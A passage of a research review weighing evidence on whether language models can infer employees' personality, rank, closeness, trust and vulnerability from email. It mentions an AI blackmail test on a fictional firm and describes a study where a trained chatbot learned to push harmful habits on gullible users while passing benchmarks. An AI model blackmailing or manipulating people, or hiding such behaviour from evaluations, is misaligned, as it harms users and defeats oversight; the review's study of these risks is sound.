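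Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) reached a far more favourable conclusion in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Seven commercial models scored people's personalities from what they said in daily video diaries or in recordings of whatever was on their mind. Wright and colleagues report that the scores' agreement with the questionnaires matched or exceeded established benchmarks, including the agreement between people's ratings of themselves and ratings by those who know them. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental-health outcomes, which suggests that they captured more than how people fill in questionnaires.

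*Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell what kind of person you are*, the University of Michigan's press release about the study, opens with the claim that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. The university later acknowledges that the study did not compare AI with the judgements of friends or family. The benchmark came from earlier research on other people. The study also had only a little over 160 participants across both samples. Even in a single sample of that size, a correlation of 0.4 would have a margin of error of about 0.13 either way, so a model that appeared slightly more accurate than friends could actually be less accurate.

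However, GPT-4 consistently judged people's personalities less accurately than their partners and outside raters did in an experiment by Derner and colleagues (2024), according to a summary in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025). The 155 Czech participants each wrote four letters of about 200 words, such as an apology and a complaint, and GPT-4 often rated them as high on a trait and rarely as low. Di Cursi and colleagues also tested five models on essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts, asking whether each trait was present or absent, and found none of them reliable.

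| Study | What the model read | People | Questionnaire items | Correlation | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | 200 Facebook updates | 1,000 | 100 | 0.29 | 59% |
| Peters and colleagues | Chat with covert assessor | 566 across all three versions | 60 | 0.443 | 65% |
| | Chat with acquaintance | | 60 | 0.218 | 57% |
| | Chat with assistant | | 60 | 0.117 | 54% |
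| Matšenas and colleagues | 20 guided chats | 33 | 50 | 0.38 to 0.58 | 62% to 70% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Recorded interview | 518 | 10 | 0.25 at most | 58% at most |

### Why the results differ

The evidence is strongest that the kind of text affects accuracy, because the chatbot experiment varied only that. All three groups had the same model, questionnaire and number of messages, and people were assigned to them at random. Accuracy was about three quarters lower with the assistant than with the covert assessor. People who want help with a spreadsheet reveal little about their character, so even a perceptive reader can't infer much from what they write.

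Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, also found that written questions designed to bring out a particular trait worked better than generic ones, because the answers contained more information about that trait. When the team trained models to predict evaluations of the answers instead of the writers' self-ratings, the correlation averaged 0.83. Models can therefore learn to judge the answers very well. Most of the error in predicting self-ratings arises either because the text leaves things out or because people misjudge themselves.

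Who chooses the subject may also explain part of the gap between the interviews and the diaries. A firefighter asked in an interview about her most frightening night would sound anxious whatever her personality, whereas people writing a diary or voicing their wandering thoughts choose their own subjects. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* that their more constrained material partly explains why they found less than Wright and colleagues did.

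That can't be the whole explanation, however. *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (Piastra and Catellani, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 2,347 essays in which psychology students had written down their thoughts for 20 minutes, and on the tweets of 294 other people. The best correlations were only 0.25 to 0.29. The essays are similar to the recordings that Wright and colleagues used, so something else must differ between the two studies.

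Beyond a page or two, the length of the text makes little difference to accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues cut their interviews to about 100 words, most correlations fell below 0.06. At 1,000 words, correlations reached 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness, and the full transcripts, which averaged nearly 3,000 words, did no better. On Facebook, too, most correlations were near their maximum well before the 200th update. Ten years of someone's email would therefore not be ten times as informative as one year.

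The short questionnaire lowered the correlations in the interview study, but not by much. Random error in a questionnaire lowers every correlation with it. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, which is 1 for an error-free measure. For conscientiousness, the reliability in the interview sample was 0.69, so 0.25 becomes 0.30. A correlation of zero stays zero after this correction. Two studies of Facebook users also suggest that the effect of a short questionnaire is small. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (2025) used a ten-item questionnaire and found correlations of 0.18 to 0.31 after correcting for its error, about what Peters and Matz had found with 100 items and no correction.

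Newer models have not clearly done better. The 2023 version of GPT-4 produced the 0.443 correlation. When Zhu and colleagues reanalyzed their interviews using GPT-5 mini for the 2026 study, its best correlation was 0.16, and its extraversion ratings had a slight negative correlation with the questionnaire scores. But GPT-5 mini is a small model, and none of these studies used the strongest models available by autumn 2026, so a stronger model might infer more from the same text.

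The way the team prepared the transcripts may have hurt the 2025 results. In the journal version, *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) say they removed punctuation and English stopwords, the very common words that older text-analysis programs ignore. Standard stopword lists include "I" and "not", so a model could read "enjoy parties" where the speaker said "I do not enjoy parties". But the 2026 study gave GPT-5 mini the interviews in conversational form, with the interviewer's questions left in, and the correlations were still weak.

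Wright and colleagues got their best agreement by averaging the scores of all their models, which cancels out errors that the models don't share. The trouble is that they share many. In the journal version of the interview study, agreement between different models' trait ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, far higher than any model's agreement with the questionnaire. Suppose seven models each correlate at 0.25 with the questionnaire and at 0.65 with one another. Their average then correlates at

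0.25 × √(7 / (1 + 6 × 0.65)) ≈ 0.30

and adding more models could never raise it above 0.31. The 2025 Facebook study likewise found only slight gains from combining GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on labelled examples, produced by far the largest improvement. In the 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on the transcripts and questionnaire scores of 80% of their participants and tested it on the other 20%, about 104 people. In the better of two runs, it reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. Extraversion was 0.39 in one run and 0.17 in the other, though the settings were identical, and openness was slightly below zero in both.

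A correlation of 0.72 is surprisingly high, since error in the questionnaire limits even a perfect judge to about 0.83. It may be this high because the sample pools five studies, each with its own questions, so a trained model can easily distinguish a firefighter from a student. The model could then learn each group's average score, including any differences in how the studies recorded scores. A zero-shot model has no access to those averages.

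Another result also fits this explanation. A simpler program predicted conscientiousness better after training on 82 people (0.58) than on all 414 (0.48), which might happen if the useful clue were easy to learn. Zhu and colleagues think the program's untuned settings may be partly responsible, and they caution that the results may not hold equally for any single population. A test on the firefighters alone would show how much of the 0.72 comes from group averages, which would not help tell apart similar accountants in one department.

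Fine-tuning generally seems to help. Chawota and colleagues also found that it gave the best results and zero-shot use the worst, and on Facebook the trained program did modestly better than the untrained models, scoring 0.37 to their 0.29. But training requires questionnaire scores from people who wrote the same kind of text. An employer that gives its staff personality tests might have these scores, but access to the mail server alone usually wouldn't provide them.

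None of these studies tested models on office email. It is probably one of the less revealing kinds of text, because people write most of it to get something done, as they did with the helpful assistant. Chats between colleagues who like each other may be closer to the diaries in how much they reveal. For a zero-shot model that reads only ordinary work messages, a reasonable guess is a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3, at which the model would place 53% to 60% of employees on the correct side of the median.

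GPT-4o's stated confidence was also not a reliable guide to which of its ratings were accurate. Piastra and Catellani asked the model to state its confidence in each rating. It reported more confidence when it gave high scores, but these were no more accurate. As the researchers cut the number of tweets it could read, the correlations fell towards zero, while its stated confidence remained fairly high.

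### Which traits bear on trustworthiness?

Agreeableness and conscientiousness are the Big Five traits closest to what people mean by trustworthy. Agreeable people tend to be considerate and cooperative, and conscientious people tend to keep their promises. Models' zero-shot ratings of these two traits are not consistently more accurate than their ratings of the other three. In the recorded interviews, conscientiousness had the highest correlation of the five, but it was only 0.25. On Facebook it had the lowest, with GPT-4 reaching 0.26. Agreeableness had the lowest correlation in the Tartu chats.

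Even a perfect score on both traits would not measure honesty, since an embezzler can be pleasant and keep meticulous records. The ten-item questionnaire includes the item "is generally trusting", which measures how readily a person trusts others. That may bear on how easily he can be deceived, but it doesn't show whether he keeps secrets.

Some psychologists use a six-trait model called HEXACO, which adds honesty-humility to traits resembling the Big Five. People who score high on honesty-humility are sincere and fair, and have little interest in exploiting others for money or status. It is therefore the most relevant trait for judging whether someone would keep a secret or take a bribe. Matšenas and colleagues cite one attempt to predict the HEXACO traits from text, in which Dai, Jayaratne and Jayatilleke (2022) trained a model called InterviewBERT on job-interview answers. The correlation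 averaged 0.37 and reached 0.45 for openness.

We can infer almost nothing about honesty-humility from those two figures. If openness was the highest of the six traits, honesty-humility could be anywhere from about zero to 0.45 and the average could still be 0.37. InterviewBERT was also trained for this one task, so its results don't show what a general-purpose model could infer without such training. The other studies all measured the Big Five or psychological symptoms, neither of which includes honesty as a separate trait.

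Self-report is an especially poor standard for measuring honesty. A dishonest applicant has good reason to present himself as honest in the interview and on the questionnaire. A model that rated him as honest based on the interview would then agree with his questionnaire score and count as accurate. Ratings from former colleagues, or records of conduct such as false expense claims, would be a better test because the applicant doesn't write them.

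## Can models work out who is close to whom, who holds power and who trusts whom?

Who trusts whom in a company can differ from both the organisation chart and the record of who writes to, phones and meets whom. A model that reads the company's mail can count the emails and often look up the chart, but it has to infer who trusts whom.

Messages offer many clues to a relationship. People write more often to some colleagues than to others, and answer some of them faster. They open with "Dear Dr Osei" or "hey you". A manager can write "figures by noon, please", while a junior employee asks whether there might be time to look at something. Two people who once had a terrible week in Leeds can write "not another Leeds" without explaining it. People also tend to pick up the wording of whoever they are answering. But most of these clues fit more than one relationship. An employee who replies within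 two minutes at ten at night may be writing to a close friend or to a boss she is afraid of.

### Who outranks whom

Research on rank in office email has relied heavily on the Enron collection. *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy* (Josephs, Peng and Crawford, 2022) lists studies from 2004 to 2020, most of which tried to classify employees by rank using their email counts or their position in the network of correspondents.

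Agarwal, Omuya and colleagues (2012), in *A Comprehensive Gold Standard for the Enron Organizational Hierarchy*, built the ground truth for one of the larger tests by hand. They searched the emails for attached organisation charts and copied out the reporting lines of 1,518 employees, which gave them 13,724 pairs in which one person stood above the other, directly or through other managers. A model with the same archive could have read these reporting lines from the attachments instead of inferring them.

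For each pair of employees, their program counted how many people each had corresponded with and predicted that the one with more correspondents was senior. It didn't use the text of the emails. Its predictions were right for 83.9% of the pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

That figure is probably too high for an ordinary company. The archive has complete mailboxes for only 158 people, whom investigators chose because they seemed relevant to the legal case, so they tended to be senior. Having a complete mailbox also makes a person appear to have more correspondents. The program scored 93.8% on pairs in which only one person belonged to this group. When both did, which is closer to what an employer would have, it scored 79.3%. The program also had to be told that one of the two people was above the other, because it could not tell a manager and her subordinate from two people in unrelated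 departments.

Counting contacts is a poor way to find the people at the very top. In *Network Analysis with the Enron Email Corpus* (2014), only two of the main executives ranked in the top ten on any measure of how central a person was in the network. The chairman, Kenneth Lay, came fourth on one measure. On another, the top eight were all women and most of the top ten were lawyers, perhaps because many departments needed a lawyer to look at their contracts. *Email as Spectroscopy*, an earlier study of a laboratory's email logs, also found only some similarities between the email network and the lab's formal structure.

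Wording helps too. Eric Gilbert's *Phrases that signal workplace hierarchy* (2012) found that "thought you would" strongly suggests an Enron email is going to someone more senior, while "let's discuss" suggests the opposite. According to Georgia Tech's *Email Language Tips Off Work Hierarchy* (2012), a press release about the study, "weekend" and "voicemail" also tend to appear in emails to superiors. Agarwal and colleagues used Gilbert's phrases to predict who was more senior in about 2,600 pairs who had written to each other, and were right 82.4% of the time. Using the number of people each person corresponded with gave the right answer for 87.6% of the same pairs. For the other four-fifths of the pairs, the archive held no emails between the two people, so a program that relied on how they wrote to each other could only guess.

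Phrases picked out from one company's email may not work elsewhere. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, looked for a sign of power that would carry over from one setting to another. They used real discussions between Wikipedia editors and real oral arguments before the US Supreme Court, and measured how much people echo each other's use of small words such as articles, prepositions and pronouns. For articles, the measure is

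coordination = P(reply has an article, given that the message has one) − P(reply has an article)

Suppose 60% of all Ben's replies to Anna contain an article ("a", "an" or "the"), rising to 66% when her message contains one. His coordination towards her is then six percentage points, a difference neither of them would notice.

People echoed the language of powerful people more than that of others. Wikipedia editors echoed administrators, who can block other editors, more than they echoed ordinary editors, and lawyers echoed the justices more than the justices echoed them. After editors became administrators, they echoed other people less than before, and other people echoed them more. Because this compares the same people before and after promotion, it is good evidence that power itself makes a difference. But personality also matters. Future administrators echoed others more than ordinary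 editors did before they were promoted, so someone who echoes everyone may just be sociable.

The team then had programs guess which of two people had the higher status, with these results:

| Clues | Wikipedia | Supreme Court | Trained on court, tested on Wikipedia | Trained on Wikipedia, tested on court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echoing of small words | 57.7% | 70.4% | 57.1% | 55.0% |
| All the words used | 51.4% | 99.5% | 45.2% | 40.1% |

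The program that used all the words was almost perfect in court, where lawyers begin sentences with phrases like "Your honor", but such phrases were no help on Wikipedia. Echoing still worked in a new setting, though only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. In an informal check, two people who knew Wikipedia well got about 70% right. A modern language model's training data already shows who says "Your honor" to whom, so the model might need no further training to read a courtroom transcript. It would still need a particular firm's mail to learn that firm's habits.

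### Who is close to whom

Echoing someone's language is a poor sign of friendship. Lawyers echoed the justices who went on to vote against them more than those who voted for them, apparently because those were the justices they needed to win over.

Before language models, researchers mostly measured closeness by asking people to rate their own friendships. For *Predicting Tie Strength With Social Media* (2009), Gilbert and Karahalios had 35 people, mainly students and staff at the University of Illinois, rate 2,184 of their Facebook friendships by answering five questions. A program then predicted the ratings from 74 variables and told strong ties from weak ones more than 85% of the time. Some of the variables came from messages between the friends, such as how many words they used about family, money or health. Many others had nothing to do with wording, including days since last contact,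 mutual friends and photos of the two together, so the 85% figure is weak evidence of what a reader could infer from the messages alone.

Spiliotopoulos, Pereira and Oakley had less success with 18 variables in *Predicting Tie Strength with the Facebook API*. Their model distinguished strong from weak ties 65.9% of the time, across 1,728 friendships that 90 people had rated. It did better at identifying very strong ties (86.3%), but a program that never answered "very strong" could score about as well if such ties were rare. Both studies accepted one person's view of the friendship, so a one-sided attachment could count as a strong tie. At work, contact is probably a worse guide to closeness than on Facebook, because people have to write to colleagues they dislike.

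*Who Are They to Each Other?* (Guan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on words alone, using transcripts of 607 real conversations, each between two people talking in person. The team left out the part of the dataset in which actors improvised assigned scenes. This makes the test more realistic, because an actor or scriptwriter has to show an audience within a few lines that two characters are sisters, whereas real sisters have no reason to mention it.

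The first task was to judge whether the two speakers already knew each other. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was right 67.7% of the time with a simple prompt. The team's best method, in which three copies of the model compete and a judge eliminates the weaker answers, reached 71.2%. Answering "familiar" every time would have scored higher than either, because 72.7% of the pairs did know each other.

The models did get some information from the transcripts. A program that always answers "familiar" never identifies strangers, so its average F1 score across the two classes is only about 42%. GPT-5 mini scored 60.4% on this measure, and the best method scored 62.5%. The models found some of the strangers but also mistook many acquainted pairs for strangers.

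The models were worse at naming the relationship. Always answering "friends" would have been right for 62% of the 441 pairs who knew each other, but GPT-5 mini chose the right relationship for only 42.6%, and the best method for 46.0%. GPT-5 mini correctly labelled two of the 102 family pairs and two of the 15 pairs of coworkers. The family result may be partly due to the labels, because the model chose from nine categories, including "siblings" and "parent/child", while the test used only four. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, did slightly worse than GPT-5 mini, and its accuracy fell further at its highest reasoning setting.

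Human readers found the task hard too. Nine people read transcripts from a sample of 50 conversations, and 70.6% of their judgements about whether the speakers knew each other were correct, compared with 76% for GPT-5 mini on the same sample. They also disagreed a lot, with an agreement score of 0.21, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. A different group, who heard the recordings as well as reading the transcripts, had a better average F1 than the first group (65.4%, against 57.8%). Much of the model's difficulty may therefore come from what the transcript leaves out. A company archive may hold years of messages between the same two people, which would give the model far more evidence than one conversation.

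### One exchange, two readings

An invented exchange between two colleagues shows how ambiguous a few lines can be. Marcus returns from two weeks' leave and writes to Dana, "Thank you so much for stepping in on Hartley while I was away. You really didn't have to! Let's catch up properly soon." Four minutes later, Dana replies, "Any time! You know me, can't leave anything alone. So glad you're back."

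Dana and Marcus could easily be friends, but they could also be rivals. If they are friends, Dana looked after a client so that Marcus could enjoy his holiday, he is grateful, and she is joking at her own expense. But if Hartley is Marcus's biggest client and Dana started calling them without asking him, "You really didn't have to" is a complaint, and by "can't leave anything alone" Dana means that she isn't sorry. When they catch up, they will argue about who keeps the client. Dana's quick reply fits either reading, because rivals also watch their inboxes.

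Other messages could settle it. The friendly reading becomes much more likely if, before he left, Marcus asked Dana to look after Hartley, and the hostile one if he writes to their manager the next morning to confirm that Hartley is still his client. Dana's emails to other people would also help, since her exclamation marks mean little if she uses them in every email. What each of them writes about the other to a third person may be better evidence than anything they write to each other. A model with the whole archive could check all of this, but it couldn't check whether they eat lunch together unless someone had recorded it, for example in a calendar.

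It also matters whether their manager was copied in. If she was, Marcus could hardly avoid thanking Dana, so his thanks reveal very little. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, give a mathematical account of this kind of reasoning. In inverse planning, an observer works backwards from what people did to the wishes and circumstances that would make it a sensible choice. In their model, an action is worth its reward minus the effort it takes and the discomfort it causes, where

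discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

Risk is how much the action exposes people to each other, for example by revealing a secret. I is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 (completely formal) to 1 (completely intimate). γ controls how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises.

Suppose Priya gives Tom her password so that he can file a report for her, when she could instead ask the IT department to give him access. If sharing the password has a risk of 4, γ is 1, and I is 0.9 for close colleagues and 0.1 for distant ones, then the discomfort is 0.4 if they are close and 3.6 if they are distant. Assume, as such models usually do, that the odds of choosing one option over another grow exponentially with the difference in their value.

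| | Effort of asking IT | Chance that close colleagues share the password | Chance that distant colleagues do | How many times likelier if close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT answers quickly | 1 | 65% | 7% | 9.3 |
| IT is closed for the weekend | 5 | 99% | 80% | 1.2 |

Sharing a password is strong evidence of closeness if IT could have helped instead, but almost no evidence if IT was closed. A model given the email containing the password, but not IT's opening hours, can't distinguish the two cases.

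Chen and colleagues tested their account in six preregistered experiments with 1,554 people, who read short made-up stories. In one story, two people bite from the same burrito. Readers took this as a sign of an intimate relationship, but a weaker sign if the pair badly wanted the food or would have had trouble getting a knife to divide it. Across the food stories in which readers judged the relationship, the model's predictions correlated at 0.987 with readers' average changes of opinion. The model did about as well on other stories, including some about trading gossip, comparing salaries and letting someone use an unlocked phone.

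These experiments show how people interpret relationships in stories, but they can't show whether people are right about real ones. The results are somewhat encouraging about what language models can contribute. A language model generated the alternatives open to the characters and rated the effort and risk of each, and the predictions based on its suggestions closely matched human judgement. But the stories included the circumstances that mattered, and an email archive may leave them out.

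### Who trusts whom

Closeness and trust are different, since a woman can love her brother and still not trust him with money. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and three open-weight models five invented conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student. After each one, the models had to describe what the two people wanted and how much they trusted each other, considering whether each seemed willing, competent and safe to rely on.

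The paper scores the models' answers on two of the conversations from 0 to 3 by comparing them with the first author's reading. In one conversation, the student has missed a second deadline, and three of the four models got full marks for answering that trust was low. The low trust was easy to identify, because the professor tells the student that "trust is built on results" and complains about his delays. GPT-4o also wrongly stated that the professor had asked for a clearer methodological approach. Since the two people are fictional, the pilot can only show that the models' answers often match one researcher's reading of a conversation about trust.

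A better check is whether people's trust turned out to be misplaced. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) used 249 online games of Diplomacy to do this. Players take the part of European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then submit their moves at the same time, so an ally can promise support and invade instead. The record of moves shows who betrayed whom, and when. The messages are real attempts to persuade, although the players are playing roles in a game that rewards deceit.

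The team matched each alliance that ended in betrayal with a lasting one of similar length, and used only messages from before the final friendly move. Players who later betrayed their ally wrote more positively than players in lasting alliances. They also used fewer words about future plans than their victims. In one game, Austria answered a proposal from Germany with "Sounds like a perfect plan!", thanked its "Bruder" and then immediately invaded. Politeness was harder to interpret. The future traitor was slightly more polite than the victim over the whole alliance, but became less polite as the attack approached, while the victim became more polite.

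A program using clues like these could tell alliances that would end in betrayal from lasting ones 57% of the time, compared with 52% by chance. Niculae and colleagues write that the program outperformed the players, who did not anticipate the betrayal. That comparison is unfair to the players, because the study counted only alliances in which the victim was still cooperating. A player who became suspicious and attacked first would not be counted among the victims.

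An accuracy of 57% would be of little use in an office. Suppose one working relationship in twenty is about to end in betrayal, and the program is right 57% of the time whether or not a betrayal is coming. Only about one in fifteen of its warnings would be correct. A modern language model may well do better than this program, which relied on features like sentiment scores and word counts. But Niculae and colleagues doubt that anyone could detect betrayal with high accuracy, since a reliable method would also show people how to avoid being betrayed. Would-be traitors could also use such a method to learn to change how they write.

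Researchers have recovered the formal organization chart from real office email more successfully than who is in contact with whom or who trusts whom, and counting correspondents worked better than reading phrases. The emails record part of the pattern of contact, but not phone calls or lunches. Neither the pilot nor the Diplomacy study measured trust between colleagues, so they can't show whether a model could infer it from their messages.

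Gossip might show who trusts whom, because passing on a rumour can get the sender into trouble if the recipient repeats it. In *Have You Heard?*, Mitra and Gilbert found gossip at every level of Enron, and people were most likely to gossip with their peers. A chart of reporting lines doesn't show these connections. To test this properly, researchers would ask employees in private which colleagues they would trust with a damaging secret, then have a model predict their answers from the company's email. They should also compare the model's predictions with those based on a simple count of emails between each pair, since people may just write most to the colleagues they trust.

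## Can models tell who is vulnerable, and to what?

An employee may be vulnerable to pressure because of a compromising fact, a present state such as distress, debt or loneliness, or a lasting disposition to comply or be deceived. If somebody has written down the compromising fact, such as an admission that a safety inspection never took place, a model only has to search for it. A present state usually has to be inferred, because people tend to hide their troubles at work, although a search is enough when someone writes that she can't pay her rent. A lasting disposition nearly always has to be inferred, because hardly anybody describes himself as gullible in an email, and the most gullible people may not know they are.

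### Facts already written down

A model connected to the email archive can read every mailbox, whereas a human insider learns a secret only if somebody tells her or she notices it. The model is therefore probably better at finding secrets that people put in writing. But Anthropic's blackmail test used a fictional firm, so it does not show how often real office mail contains a secret that could be used for blackmail, or whether the person threatened would give in.

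A model can also find the right sentence and misread it. It may take a joke about "my drinking problem" literally. It may also attribute a fact to the wrong person, as sometimes happened in the smartphone study by Radway and colleagues, and that mistake is worse when the fact is misconduct.

How vulnerable someone is to exposure also depends on who already knows. Suppose the archive contains an email in which a manager made a false expense claim six years ago. If his director dealt with it at the time in a private conversation, threatening to expose him would not work, but the email would look just as damaging as if nobody had found out. A colleague of fifteen years would probably know that the whole floor had heard the story.

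### Distress and other present states

Researchers have tested models on depression in some detail, but several results that look excellent are less impressive given what the model was reading. *The MADRS Pipeline* (Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built for a clinical-trials company, that turns recorded interviews into scores on a ten-symptom depression scale. Its overall scores correlated at 0.867 with expert raters' scores. But the interviewers had asked the patients about those symptoms, so the model mostly had to convert the answers into numbers.

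Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, tested how much this matters. They gave 110 people at a university two interviews, one about symptoms of depression and one about their life history. Models that read the symptom interview predicted the score from that interview almost perfectly. Their advantage over models that read the life-history interview disappeared when the team compared the predictions with a separate questionnaire. Predictions from each interview correlated with the questionnaire at about 0.54, which would put roughly 68% of people on the correct side of the median.

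That is still a strong result by the standards of psychology, and it came from a life-history interview that wasn't designed to measure depression. But the interview included questions about sleep, eating and mental health, which colleagues seldom discuss in writing. For unprompted text, Li and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which an older kind of program predicted depression scores from Facebook updates with a correlation of 0.37. At that correlation, the program would place about 62% of people on the correct side.

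*Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* (Lho, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, on 1,064 psychiatric patients in Seoul who had completed unfinished sentences about themselves, their families and other people. GPT-4o read the sentences about the self and judged whether each patient was at high risk of depression, without being shown any examples. Its judgments matched the patients' scores on standard questionnaires 81.4% of the time, but 810 of the patients were depressed by that measure, so answering "yes" for everybody would have been right 76% of the time. The published figures imply that GPT-4o identified about 90% of the depressed patients and wrongly flagged about 46% of the others. For suicide risk, where the two groups were closer in size, it was right 73.4% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer.

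Some reviews are more favourable. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* concludes that language-based models screen for depression about as well as standard questionnaires do, but that their real-world performance needs more study. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* describes a study by Shin and colleagues in which a model with no special training read personal diaries and identified 93% of the depressed writers. Its balanced accuracy of 84% implies that it wrongly flagged about 24% of the rest. People write down how they feel in diaries, so this is close to the best case. Results also often fail to carry over from one kind of text to another. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) notes that models trained on Reddit often do worse on Twitter posts or clinical interviews.

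Phone typing is closer to the messages people send at work. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* tested whether GPT-4o mini could pick out suicidal language in what young people had typed on their phones. The study tried instructions without examples on a few entries and dropped them because the model did not separate suicidal language well from general signs of depression or anxiety. The model was small, the trial was informal, and the labels came from people reading the entries, not from clinical interviews. But confusing one kind of distress with another would also be a serious weakness in an office, where someone looking for an employee in debt would gain little from a list that also included the bereaved and the overworked.

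### The same interview, different verdicts

Models that are about equally accurate can pick out very different people. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) combined 11 open models with different instructions and scoring rules to make 880 "raters". Each one scored the same 189 interviews, and Lin compared the scores with a questionnaire on which a total of 10 or more suggests depression.

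Lin measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a rater gives a higher score to a randomly chosen depressed person than to a randomly chosen person who isn't depressed. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The median rater reached 0.75. The typical versions of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had almost the same AUC, at 0.81 and 0.80. But out of 100 people like those in the study, 30 of whom would be depressed, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. Mistral would flag more people because it gave everyone higher scores.

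Small changes to the instructions had large effects. Some versions had the model answer with letters, from A for "not at all" to D for "nearly every day". Reversing the letters changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points for the median model, and by as much as 85. Half of the raters flagged one participant whose mild symptoms were well below the threshold. An employer who ran a single model once would get one list of names and wouldn't know that a slightly different instruction would have produced a different list.

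Someone with questionnaire scores for a few dozen people can correct part of this. When Lin used 40 such people to reset each rater's threshold, average accuracy on the others rose from 61% to 75%, but a program that flagged nobody would be right about 70% of the time. Larger models were no better calibrated, but they ranked people better, so the strongest models of 2026 might rank them better still.

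The raters may have been picking up distress in general. Only 4% of them tracked scores on the depression questionnaire significantly more closely than scores on one for post-traumatic stress. People's own answers to the two questionnaires correlated at 0.84, so these interviews can't show whether a model could tell the two conditions apart. Among people with similar symptoms, the raters also tended to flag those who talked more.

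None of these studies measured loneliness or debt. A search of payroll or bank correspondence may reveal a debt directly, but there is rarely a comparable record of loneliness. Such states are also temporary, and a long email archive includes many crises that ended years ago.

### Who is easily deceived?

The best-known evidence that a model can single out gullible people comes from an experiment with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Meta model, Llama 3 8B, to earn good ratings from these users. In the most relevant part, the model played a therapy chatbot, and users told it about problems such as gambling, smoking or a violent temper.

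Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a profile for each simulated user, with an age, a job, a history and some character traits, along with an opening message. The team instructed Claude to suggest that some users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the rest were independent. Another copy of Llama 3 8B then played the user and rated the chatbot's reply from 1 to 10. The simulated gullible users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful habit. Training rewarded the highest-rated conversations and penalised the lowest-rated ones.

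Even when only 2% of the users were gullible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language were no different from before training.

In the main experiment, however, the chatbot received a profile as a kind of memory of the user, so the model could read who was gullible instead of having to work it out. In one profile, an IT manager "tends to follow suggestions without questioning". Such notes don't usually exist for real people, although a company's personnel files may contain something similar.

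Williams and colleagues therefore tried other versions, in which half of the users were gullible. When they removed the profile but left clear hints in the opening message, the model learned its harmful behaviour faster than before. When the hints were faint, the model was poor at distinguishing the two groups after one message but did so easily after a second exchange. When both groups opened with identical messages, so only the later conversation could distinguish them, the trained model gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% with the others.

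In the most revealing version of the experiment, gullible users liked red, the others liked blue, and nothing else set them apart. The model learned this difference faster than it had learned a difference in character. Liking red has nothing to do with gullibility, so the experiment shows that a model can learn whatever cue predicts a reward, which is a different skill from recognising a gullible stranger. Learning the cue also took many rated conversations. A chatbot company that trains on user ratings has these, but a model reading a firm's email for the first time does not.

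To test whether models can tell who is vulnerable, and to what, researchers would have a model read people's ordinary writing and then check its guesses against what those people did when somebody tried to deceive or pressure them. It is hard to find a study from 2025 or 2026 that does this. *Assessing Socio-Cyber Vulnerability Using Survey and Social Media Data* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is probably the nearest. It presents an index of how vulnerable a person is to online scams, calculated for 4,596 American adults from a 2020 survey and for 450 posts from a Reddit forum where people report scams.

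The survey version separated victims from non-victims much better than two existing indexes did. But one of those was designed to rate flaws in software and the other the vulnerability of whole communities, so neither is a demanding comparison. The result is also partly circular, because the new index counts past encounters with scams, and the losses that followed, as part of a person's vulnerability.

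The Reddit version does use writing. Based on earlier research, it treats unconfident wording as a sign of vulnerability and words such as "no" and "never" as a sign of scepticism. But the writers were already describing a scam, and someone who has just lost their savings may sound unconfident for that reason. Mitra and colleagues compared victims with non-victims only in the survey, so their study can't show whether the wording would have identified victims beforehand.

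Other surveys have found characteristics a model could look for. A Dutch study found that people with low self-control were more often victims of fraud, and a study of older adults found the same for those who were lonely or had been through bad experiences. Loneliness can pass, so some of what looks like a gullible character may be temporary. But if loneliness is only weakly linked to fraud, and a model can only guess roughly who is lonely, it could infer very little about any one person's risk.

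Related research leaves the same gap. *PreScam* (2026) tests whether models can forecast how a scam conversation will develop, which current models do poorly, but it doesn't cover which people would fall for one. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that whether models' personality ratings predict real-world outcomes remains "largely untested".

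### Why a good test still names the wrong people

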